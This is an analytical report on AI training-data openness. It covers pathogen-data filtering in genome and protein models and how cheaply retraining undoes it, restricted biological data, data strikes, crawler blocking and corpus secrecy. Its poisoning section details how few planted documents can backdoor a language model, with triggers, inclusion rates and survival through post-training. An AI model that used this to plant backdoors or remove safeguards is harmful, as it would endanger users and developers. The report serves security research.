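Biology is a harder test of filtering because much of the excluded material is already in public databases. In February 2025, the nonprofit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), its developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. They published the weights, code and training data. Evo 2 is therefore fully open, but its public corpus lacks the material needed to undo its main safeguard.

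The omission made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Two groups then tested whether further training would reverse this. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that it partly did. The model became much better at predicting the sequences in its new training data, but on viruses it had not seen, its advantage over a control model was not statistically significant. In a separate test on the properties of an unseen virus, it scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so the retrained model added little to existing capabilities for that task.

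In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that further training quickly restored, in some cases, the ability that leaving viruses out of the training data was meant to limit. Training on some viruses improved the model's predictions for close relatives but had little or no effect on those for more distant ones. Even before this further training, the model contained some relevant information about the excluded viruses.

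Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure what share of the lost ability had returned. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this by pretraining their own protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering weakened the viral abilities of larger models more than those of smaller ones. On one prediction task, enlarging the filtered model improved its performance on viral proteins only about 36% as much as enlarging the unfiltered model did, though that figure has a wide margin of error. On other proteins, the improvement was 99% as large.

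Further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model, though it made the model slightly worse at other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable when the relevant data is available. The computing figure leaves out the cost of finding and preparing that data. They consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the data is public.

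Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring the viral abilities took a larger share of the original training in larger protein models, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share needed shrank with size in their language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each protein model only once, and no model in either study had more than 3 billion weights. It is therefore unclear whether filtering would be harder or easier to reverse in a leading model, which would be much larger.

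*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws a similar lesson from the Evo 2 tests. It explains that when the weights and the missing data are both public, filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. Retraining a model has historically taken time and skill, and AI coding agents may well reduce the need for both.

Filtering also limits legitimate users. Black and colleagues warn that weakening a model's understanding of viruses could hold back work on vaccines. A vaccine laboratory must retrain the model to gain the missing ability, just as a malicious user would, although the laboratory will usually have better data and more expertise.

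### Restricting access to the missing data

If filtering works only while outsiders lack the removed material, governments could try to control that material. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what it could teach an AI model. The vast majority would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. The highest would cover data that could help a model learn how to make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed some form of data control at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

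For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments, like those that already hold medical records in England and Wales. Approved scientists would send in code to run on the data, and only checked results could leave. Nobody could take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material, because the weights could contain much of the restricted knowledge. If a pathogen were causing a serious outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about it.

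Restricting access to the data would give leverage to whoever decides which scientists can use it. Model developers would also need permission, but they might become freer to publish weights. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that open release is less worrying if nobody can easily get the data needed to retrain a model for harmful uses.

The protein experiments provide some support for this. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only certain families of viruses, the models became worse at those families and did not make up the loss by learning from other families. Since Wei and colleagues found that learning carries over between close relatives, a restriction would have to cover whole groups of related viruses to be effective. However, several of the researchers who tested these models also helped write the proposal, so the evidence is not independent of it.

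The restrictions would apply mainly to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public. They would also work only if a model needs data closely related to an ability to gain it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If future models can infer more from unrestricted data, the levels will have to change.

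## Can outsiders change a model by poisoning or withdrawing its training data?

People without access to a model's weights can still affect it through the text its developer collects. They can poison the data by planting text where developers gather it, so that models trained on it behave differently. They can also refuse to supply text. They must do either before training, so they can influence only future models.

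### What planted text can do

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the makers of many large image datasets published lists of web addresses instead of the images themselves. Users downloaded the images later, when the content at an address might have changed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider with $60 could have altered 0.01% of either of two such datasets. They knew of no real attack of this kind. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied, and the maintainers of six then added a check that compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original.

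This left open how much planted text it takes to affect a language model. Researchers had usually assumed it takes a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. Here the model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise.

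A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

The test behaviour was narrow, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. Anthropic writes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier work found harder to plant. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that the researchers had planted to make a model switch from English to German.

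Two studies from 2026 did include post-training, and their results differ. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful backdoor survived clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion weights, and that it was stronger in larger models. The largest model misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. In most of these tests, planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, which is far more than 250 documents.

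In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted an opinion rather than a backdoor, using text that praised one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's preference for that company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 2.6 percentage points of the difference remained, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. A possible but untested explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data affects a model's general opinions but rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it leaves the backdoor intact.

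Poisoning is a poor way to modify a model. Someone who plants poisoned text can't choose which developers will collect it, has to wait for the next training run, and can't tell whether it worked until the model is available. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is a much better way to make a useful change. But outsiders can't fine-tune the weights of a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2 themselves, so poisoning is one of the few ways they could change them without the developer's permission.

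### Would a secret corpus prevent poisoning?

Attackers benefit from knowing a developer's sources and filters, as Zingg and colleagues mention. With the image datasets, for example, attackers could see from the published lists exactly which addresses mattered. Graf and colleagues expect that an attacker could also tailor text to the published filters of a fully open language model, but say nobody has measured how much this would help.

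Keeping the corpus secret gives limited protection, because developers collect much of the public web whether or not they say so. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the developer's data mixture. But they put the planted text into the corpus themselves, so they didn't test how an outsider would get it there. Anthropic considers getting text into the corpus the main obstacle for attackers.

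Graf and colleagues estimated how often outsiders could get planted text into a training corpus. They simulated adding text to other people's web pages, then ran the pages through the public filters behind the Dolma 3 corpus. The chance that text aimed at a random page would end up in the finished corpus was about 0.13%. This is small, but 0.13% of the pages would be about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate applies to one public set of filters, and secret filters might catch more or less of the planted text.

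Secrecy probably makes attacks somewhat less precise, but it also makes planted text harder for outsiders to find. If users notice that a model behaves strangely after a certain phrase, anyone can search a public corpus for that phrase with a tool like OLMoTrace, but only the developer can search a secret one. Carlini and colleagues could discover the weakness in the image datasets, and the maintainers could fix it, because the lists were public.

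### Data strikes

Withdrawing data is a more open form of pressure. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, define data leverage as the power people gain from "computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". This is power over a company's decisions, which may or may not lead to a change in its models. They describe three ways to use it:

- In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data.
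- In data poisoning, they supply harmful data.
- In what the paper calls conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer.

Each additional piece of data usually improves a system less than the one before, so a small data strike hardly affects a company with a huge dataset. The same data could help a small competitor considerably. A community that wants a model to handle its language better may therefore achieve more by giving text to a small open project than by withholding it from a large company.

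Two of the same researchers had earlier simulated data strikes against a system that recommends films. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used a million ratings by 6,040 people, and then a dataset 20 times larger. The strikers deleted all their ratings but went on using the system, which could then rank films for them only by average rating. The table shows how much of the benefit of personal recommendations disappeared when 30% of users went on strike:

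| Whose recommendations | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users, including strikers | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the smaller system's accuracy to that of a method introduced in 1999. The damage looks slight in absolute terms, since a strike by 30% of users lowered the share of users' well-liked films that the system ranked correctly from 77.4% to 76.7%. Vincent, Hecht and Sen argue that such small differences are worth a lot of money to companies like Netflix, but outsiders don't have the sales figures to check this claim.

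With the larger dataset, most of the loss fell on the strikers. This has no close equivalent in a general language model, because a publisher that withholds its articles gets the same answers as everyone else. The second row is a better comparison, and there the effect shrank sharply as the dataset grew. Film ratings are very different from text, but the trend suggests that a strike against a corpus of trillions of tokens may have little effect.

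Strikes by people with something in common had more concentrated effects. When half of the women struck, the remaining women's recommendations worsened about four times as much as other users' did. For horror fans the ratio was about seven, though all of these losses were well under 1%. The equivalent for a language model would be the gap in one subject that O'Brien and colleagues created by filtering. Data owners could create such a gap only if together they held nearly all the text on a subject and withheld it before anyone had copied it. Publishers in a small language might manage this, but newspapers probably couldn't if hundreds of others reported the same events.

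Deleting data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, unless someone forces the company to retrain or withdraw the model. Vincent, Li and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

### Coordinated changes to data

A group can also keep supplying data but change it in a coordinated way. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed the theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Suppose that a fraction α of the people whose data a company uses form a collective. They want the company's classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to choose a certain category whenever an item contains a signal, such as an unusual symbol. Each member adds the signal to some data and labels it with that category. If the company's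 classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, the main result is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

S is the collective's success rate, ξ is how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data, and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly that other data favours a different category. If one item in 10,000 of the other data already contains the signal and Δ is 1, a collective that supplies 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. An imperfect classifier lowers this guarantee.

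Small groups can succeed because little else in the data competes with a rare signal. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is zero and, under the formula, a group of any size is guaranteed to succeed. A real model needs enough examples to learn from, but the formula helps explain why adding clean text didn't dilute the backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a model more than 2,000 times to label résumés with skills. A collective could control the label on any résumé containing its symbol by altering less than 0.5% of the training set, or fewer than 125 résumés. When members could change only the text and not the labels, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés in the chosen category, and they couldn't reliably make that category the model's top choice.

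Some goals require a collective to know about other people's data. For example, to plan how to make a classifier ignore the length of a video, the collective must know how length relates to the categories overall. Keeping the training data secret makes this planning harder, but members can pool their own data to estimate what they need. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how to base a strategy on the pooled data.

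Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group acted at the same time. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups, each with only partial knowledge of the others.

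Most of this work concerns classifiers and recommendation systems, which learn from their own users' data. People who write web pages don't attach labels to them, and a language model's developer may filter out text that looks odd. The theory shows that coordination can be far more effective than withdrawal, but it doesn't show that writers could steer a leading language model. Vincent, Li and colleagues warn that poisoning is inherently deceptive and may be illegal. Hardt and colleagues don't regard collective action as an attack, because members pursue legitimate interests that differ from the company's.

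### How many websites refuse AI crawlers?

Many news publishers are already doing something close to a data strike. The Reuters Institute found that 48% of the top news websites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that the share of reputable news sites refusing AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. In January 2026, Tobitt reported in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler.

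Refusal is much rarer on the web as a whole than among news sites. In 2025, 9.5% of the websites examined in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) refused the crawler of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The figure is 41.3% among the sites monitored by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But the sites that refuse hold a disproportionate amount of valuable text. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of the share of tokens covered by restrictions on AI crawlers. In the year to April 2024, that share rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in the corpora studied, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites.

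A robots.txt file is only a request and can't verify a crawler's identity. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an experiment in which compliance varied by type of crawler. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can block crawlers. It reports that as more of its customers blocked them, the share of its sites that OpenAI's main crawler reached fell from 35.46% to 28.97% in a year.

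Cloudflare went further on September 15, 2026. Constantin (2026) had reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that the company would block training crawlers from pages with advertising unless the site's owner chose otherwise. Until then, a site that blocked a training crawler could vanish from search results, because some companies used the same crawler for search and training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and stay in search.

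Publishers that refuse AI crawlers may well change future models, but not necessarily in the way they would like. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that only 9.1% of misinformation sites refused AI crawlers, compared with 60% of reputable ones. A developer that obeys these refusals will therefore collect a larger share of unreliable text, unless it filters that text out or pays for better sources.

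Refusals affect more than the large developers. *terms.txt* relays a warning that publishers who want to stop commercial training often block archives and researchers too, because robots.txt gives them no way to separate these uses. Many of the public corpora that outsiders use as substitutes come from Common Crawl. If Common Crawl loses its best sources, outsiders will have worse text for replay and continued pretraining, while a rich developer can buy a licence.

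### Being paid for data

Blocking crawlers lets publishers sell access to their content. *Web Crawler Restrictions* describes news outlets that blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose operator had a licence. Constantin reports that Cloudflare also planned to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI system's answer. That payment is for pages the system uses while answering, which need not be in any training corpus. Tobitt similarly reports that publishers at a London event heard it is "never too late" to start blocking, because chatbots have to keep fetching recent pages to stay current.

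Owners therefore seem to have the most bargaining power over text that a company will need again, and much less over text a model has already learned from, unless they can win a legal claim. Such a claim can be worth a lot, as Anthropic's settlement showed, but a payment for past copying doesn't change the model's weights. A licence does the opposite of a strike, because the publisher is paid to let the text into the model. Publishers can therefore make a lot of money without gaining any say over how a model behaves.

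Secrecy makes it harder for owners to bargain with developers or withhold their work. To bargain over a price, an owner needs to know whether a developer used the work and how much it improved the model. Most owners can't find out whether their work was used, because extraction mostly works for famous texts and the EU's required summaries don't identify individual works. An owner who blocks a crawler also can't tell whether the developer already has an older copy or got the text from another site. Apertus's corpus is open to inspection, so the owner of a page in it can find the page there.

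The value of a work is even harder for outsiders to determine. A developer can estimate it by training two small models, one with a publisher's archive and one without, and comparing them. The publisher could run the same test on a public corpus, but the result might be quite different for the developer's own mixture, where other sources may already cover the same material. The developer would therefore enter negotiations knowing far more than the publisher. The organisers of a real data strike would have a similar problem. Vincent, Hecht and Sen could calculate the damage exactly because they had every rating, but the organisers wouldn't know what share of the corpus their members had written.

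Publishing the whole corpus would let owners prove that their text is in it, but it would also give that text to everyone, which many owners would consider worse. A developer could instead let owners check whether particular documents are in the corpus without releasing any text. This would help owners bargain, but it would give no new material to people who want to modify the model.

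## Does secrecy about data concentrate control in developers?

A developer with a secret corpus knows more than the publishers it bargains with. Some critics argue that secrecy also gives it lasting control over everyone who builds on its models, even if it publishes the weights. Their argument has four steps:

1. If only the developer has the corpus, only the developer can rebuild the model with something added or left out.
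2. Only the developer can decide what the next version learns.
3. Only the developer can find out why the model behaves as it does.
4. Everyone else can therefore only adjust what the developer gives them.

The AI critic Marcus makes this case in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, written after a release by Meta. Marcus compares an open-weight model to a cake without its recipe. People can ice the cake but can't change its ingredients. Someone who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit posts in its training data can't test the idea. Someone building a legal model can't remove common law from the data before training to stop the model from confusing it with statutes.

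In *Nature* in 2024, Widder, Whittaker and West examined data alongside models, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and concluded that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) likewise notes that control over computing and development tools shapes who can build AI systems, and that creators keep most of the authority over design even in open projects. On this view, keeping training data secret is one source of control among several, and publishing the data would leave the others in place.

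### Rebuilding, choosing and explaining

Nobody outside Meta can retrain Llama with Reddit posts removed from its training data. But other researchers can train two small models on a public corpus, one with Reddit posts and one without, to test whether removing the posts makes models safer. The result might not hold for Llama, but it would still be informative.

Few people could afford to rebuild Llama even if they had its training data. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, collects the reported costs of many models. Meta used about 6.4 million chip-hours to train the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Singapore's SEA-LION team used about 76,000, roughly 1% as many, to adapt a Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages. A team that can afford to adapt a model this way usually can't afford to rebuild it.

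Lack of expertise is an obstacle as well as lack of money. Lu and colleagues write that losing one lead architect can delay a leading project by months or years, and that many of the best training techniques are secret or poorly documented. Hardware also fails often at this scale. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model.

Control over what a model's next version learns comes mainly from running the training, so developers keep it even when they publish the corpus. For example, all of Apertus's data is public, but only its team could decide how much of it to use in training the larger Apertus 1.5 model. Xu and colleagues trained that model on half the tokens they had intended, to free computing power for their next project. Outsiders can use the public data to train a different successor if they have the computing power.

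The claim about explaining a model's behaviour is stronger. Xu and colleagues abandoned their first training run for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model after its text abilities declined. The training files were scattered across personal storage directories with no complete list, and the team learned only when it checked that the run had left out the high-quality English web text, mathematics and code. The learning rate was also too high, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from the missing data. But someone with only the weights would have seen a weak model and had no way to discover the omission.

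The argument is therefore right that the holder of a corpus has some powers that no one else has. But its conclusion overstates them, because "only adjust" covers nearly everything that people currently do with open-weight models.

### Would publication loosen control of a closed model?

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, so publishing its training data could weaken Anthropic's control only through competition. Another well-funded company could add the text to its own training data, and customers who disliked something about Claude might then have a closer substitute to switch to, although it would be no easier for them to change Claude itself.

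A substitute trained on Claude's pretraining corpus would not be a copy of Claude, because the corpus doesn't include the post-training data, the code or the order in which the model saw the text. Publishing the weights would be far more useful to people who want to modify Claude, but it would also let them remove its safeguards.

Among downloadable models, the market became less concentrated as developers disclosed less about their training data, which suggests that secret data was not the main barrier keeping others out. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI fell steeply, while Chinese companies and independent developers gained.

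This is only a rough test, because downloads don't measure control and the figures leave out closed models. According to the study, DeepSeek and Qwen may also be starting a new concentration. But several newcomers evidently built popular models without access to the older companies' training data.

### What have others built from public corpora?

Four families of public data appear repeatedly in the training of recent models. DCLM and FineWeb are large filtered collections of web pages, Dolma is the Allen Institute's corpus for OLMo, and NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron datasets.

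The chip company AMD has used all of these except FineWeb as main sources. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how AMD trained a model with 3 billion weights on about 4 trillion tokens from DCLM and Dolma, using 128 of its own chips and an adapted version of OLMo's code. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a larger successor, for which AMD took web text, mathematics and code from NVIDIA's datasets and then moved to Dolma 3 for the later stages. NVIDIA is AMD's main rival in AI chips, so NVIDIA's published data helped a competitor show that its own hardware could train a good model.

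The text for Apertus 1.5 also came largely from other groups. A filtered version of DCLM made up almost half of it in the main stages. Another fifth was an improved version of the multilingual FineWeb2, which kept only the 10% of documents in each language that a classifier scored highest. Before adding a new source, the team trained a small model with that source in place of 30% of the final-stage data and checked whether the model's scores improved. Outsiders edited a corpus, tested the changes and published the result, which they could not have done if the corpus had been secret.

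NVIDIA uses data released by others too. Its report on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists FinePDFs, a public collection of text from PDF files, and OpenWebText among the training data. NVIDIA also releases new datasets, including 173 billion tokens of recent computer code and a collection of legal text. In a test on a smaller model, adding the legal text raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

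The German consortium behind Soofi S came closest to using the power that the concentration argument reserves for developers, because it in effect chose what a German-English version of an existing model would learn. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, it used the published design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and trained a new model on its own mixture of data, with extra German. Because the designs are identical, the consortium could use NVIDIA's model to measure the effect of its data. The project also required government funding, up to 512 of NVIDIA's chips and about 253,000 chip-hours.

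Most of these builders already had enormous computing resources. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes an exception, a small laboratory that trained a 2-billion-weight model on consumer graphics hardware for less than $5,090. Public corpora have therefore mostly helped organisations that had computers but no corpus, and to a lesser extent people working on very small models. Some of the larger groups could probably have built their own corpora from Common Crawl, but more slowly.

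Public data can also come with another developer's conditions. NVIDIA generated part of one Nemotron dataset with Qwen and DeepSeek models, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset must follow terms from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. AMD used the same dataset for Instella-MoE, along with preference data in which the good answers came from one Qwen model and the bad ones from a weaker one. Fully open models thus depend partly on models whose training data is secret, and they would lose a source of new training text if Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen weights.

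### How the fully open models compare

The operation counts below use the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The exception is the Apertus figure, which starts from the project's own estimate for version 1.0. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the calculation includes only the weights used.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Operations | Data released |
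|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE (16 billion weights, 2.8 billion used per token) | 7.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Mixtures of public datasets |
| OLMo 3 (32 billion) | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | The exact mixtures and the larger pools behind them |
| Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | About 17 trillion, including version 1.0 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | Every dataset, with its version and licence |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion, 55 billion used per token) | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | Most of the data |

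*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of cost. Training the 32-billion-weight model to its first "thinking" version took 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That price assumes the team already knew its recipe, so it excludes most of the earlier research. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6 million chip-hours for the first 70-billion-weight model, which would cost about $12 million at the same rate.

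Marin, which began at Stanford University, publishes more of its working process than the others. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a nonprofit called Open Athena now does most of the development, and Marin shares its discussions, data sources and the results of failed experiments. Records of failures could save other groups a lot of money, and a corpus alone doesn't contain them.

Xu and colleagues tested many of these models on the same questions before post-training. Each figure is an average score in percent:

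| Model | Pretraining data | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Factual knowledge | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion weights | Public | 53.1 | 43.5 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | Public | 54.8 | 42.6 | 40.5 |
| Marin, 8 billion | Public | 43.4 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Secret | 45.5 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Secret | 71.9 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
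| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Public | 58.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | Public | 67.5 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
| Marin, 32 billion | Public | 57.8 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | Mostly public | 76.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | Secret | 82.8 | 67.7 | 53.6 |

(Nemotron's first score leaves out one of the eight tests.)

The smaller fully open models roughly match or beat Llama 3.1, from 2024. They are far behind the newer Qwen3.5 except in languages other than English, where Apertus is slightly ahead. Among the larger models, OLMo 3 trails Qwen3.5 by about 15 points on reasoning, mathematics and code.

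Post-training narrows some gaps. The later "thinking" version, Olmo 3.1, scored 78% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 71% for the older Qwen 3 model of the same size. On difficult science questions it did worse, scoring 58% against Qwen 3's 67%. In AMD's tests, the final version of Instella-MoE averaged 73.2, compared with 69.7 for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra is about as accurate as recent open-weight models from Moonshot, Alibaba and the Chinese company Z.ai.

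The remaining gaps cannot be attributed to secret data alone. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, about six times as many as OLMo 3. Apertus also excludes restrictively licensed material and pages whose owners have refused AI crawlers, so some of its disadvantage may come from using only data it can publish. Nemotron's results suggest that a company with enough computing power can publish most of its data and still compete.

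People disagree about whether Nemotron counts as fully open. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b a3b* (2026) describes the family as having open weights, training data and recipes. Marcus calls it truly open, but Xu and colleagues list it with the open-weight models.

### Who would gain if developers published more?

Well-funded rivals would probably gain most from a published corpus, since they already have the chips and staff. They could add its best parts to their own data within weeks. Public laboratories could gain nearly as much relative to what they have now, especially in countries that want to train their own models. Zingg and colleagues expect open data to help those countries most.

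Small firms would gain less directly. Ai2 offers a 150-billion-token sample of its corpus for people with little computing power. The sample is useful for experiments, but a firm that wants a product would do much better to fine-tune an existing open-weight model. Small firms would benefit from disclosure mainly by having more models built by others to choose from.

Regulators could examine a corpus for bias or for instructions relevant to biological weapons, two of Marcus's examples. A law could give them confidential access, so the corpus wouldn't need to be public. Most users will never search a corpus, but they might benefit from researchers who check whether a model was trained on a test's questions.

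Defenders of secrecy reasonably argue that collecting, licensing and cleaning text is expensive, and that a company will spend less on it if competitors can use the result for free. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that companies became more secretive as their models became commercially useful, and that this secrecy let them keep more of the value. Lu and colleagues warn that a country gives up its models' particular advantage if it publishes their pretraining data. Their group includes researchers who work on Apertus and OLMo, so their warning does not simply reflect hostility to openness.

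This objection still applies despite the existing fully open projects, which show that open development is possible but not that every developer could afford it. None of their developers depends mainly on selling access to a model, as Anthropic does. Ai2 is a nonprofit, public universities run Apertus, and NVIDIA and AMD probably profit when other people train models because they sell chips.

Preventing misuse is a weaker reason to keep ordinary text secret, because a malicious group that can afford to pretrain a capable model can already use the Dolma or Nemotron datasets. Secrecy is easier to justify for hazardous documents that a developer has removed from its corpus, and for personal information that its filters missed.

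### Access without publication

Developers could let selected people use a corpus without releasing it to everyone. How much those people could change would depend on the terms.

A search service would let approved users look up phrases in the training data, as OLMoTrace does for public data. Someone with an open-weight model could use it to find the source of a factual error and then choose text to correct it. Someone using a closed model could only report the error to the developer.

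In a secure research environment, like those proposed for hazardous biological data, researchers could also measure the mixture of sources and train small models with and without a particular source. They might also continue pretraining an open-weight model with the original text as replay, or rebuild a small model without certain documents. But they could use the resulting models elsewhere only if the developer let the new weights leave the environment. A cautious developer might refuse because models memorise some of their training text, and researchers would then leave with what they had learned about the model but without a modified version of it.

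The developer could also train the model on its own machines, mixing its corpus with a customer's text. The customer would benefit from the original replay data without seeing it, but would depend on a service the developer could withdraw. The improvement over using a borrowed corpus might be small, given how well one protected Qwen.

Licensing the whole corpus to a few public laboratories would transfer the most power, because they could train complete models and publish the weights. Some of the licences under which the developer obtained the data would probably forbid this. Who chose the laboratories would also matter, because the developer could favour researchers unlikely to criticise or compete with it, while an independent body could admit those with the strongest reasons to build something different.
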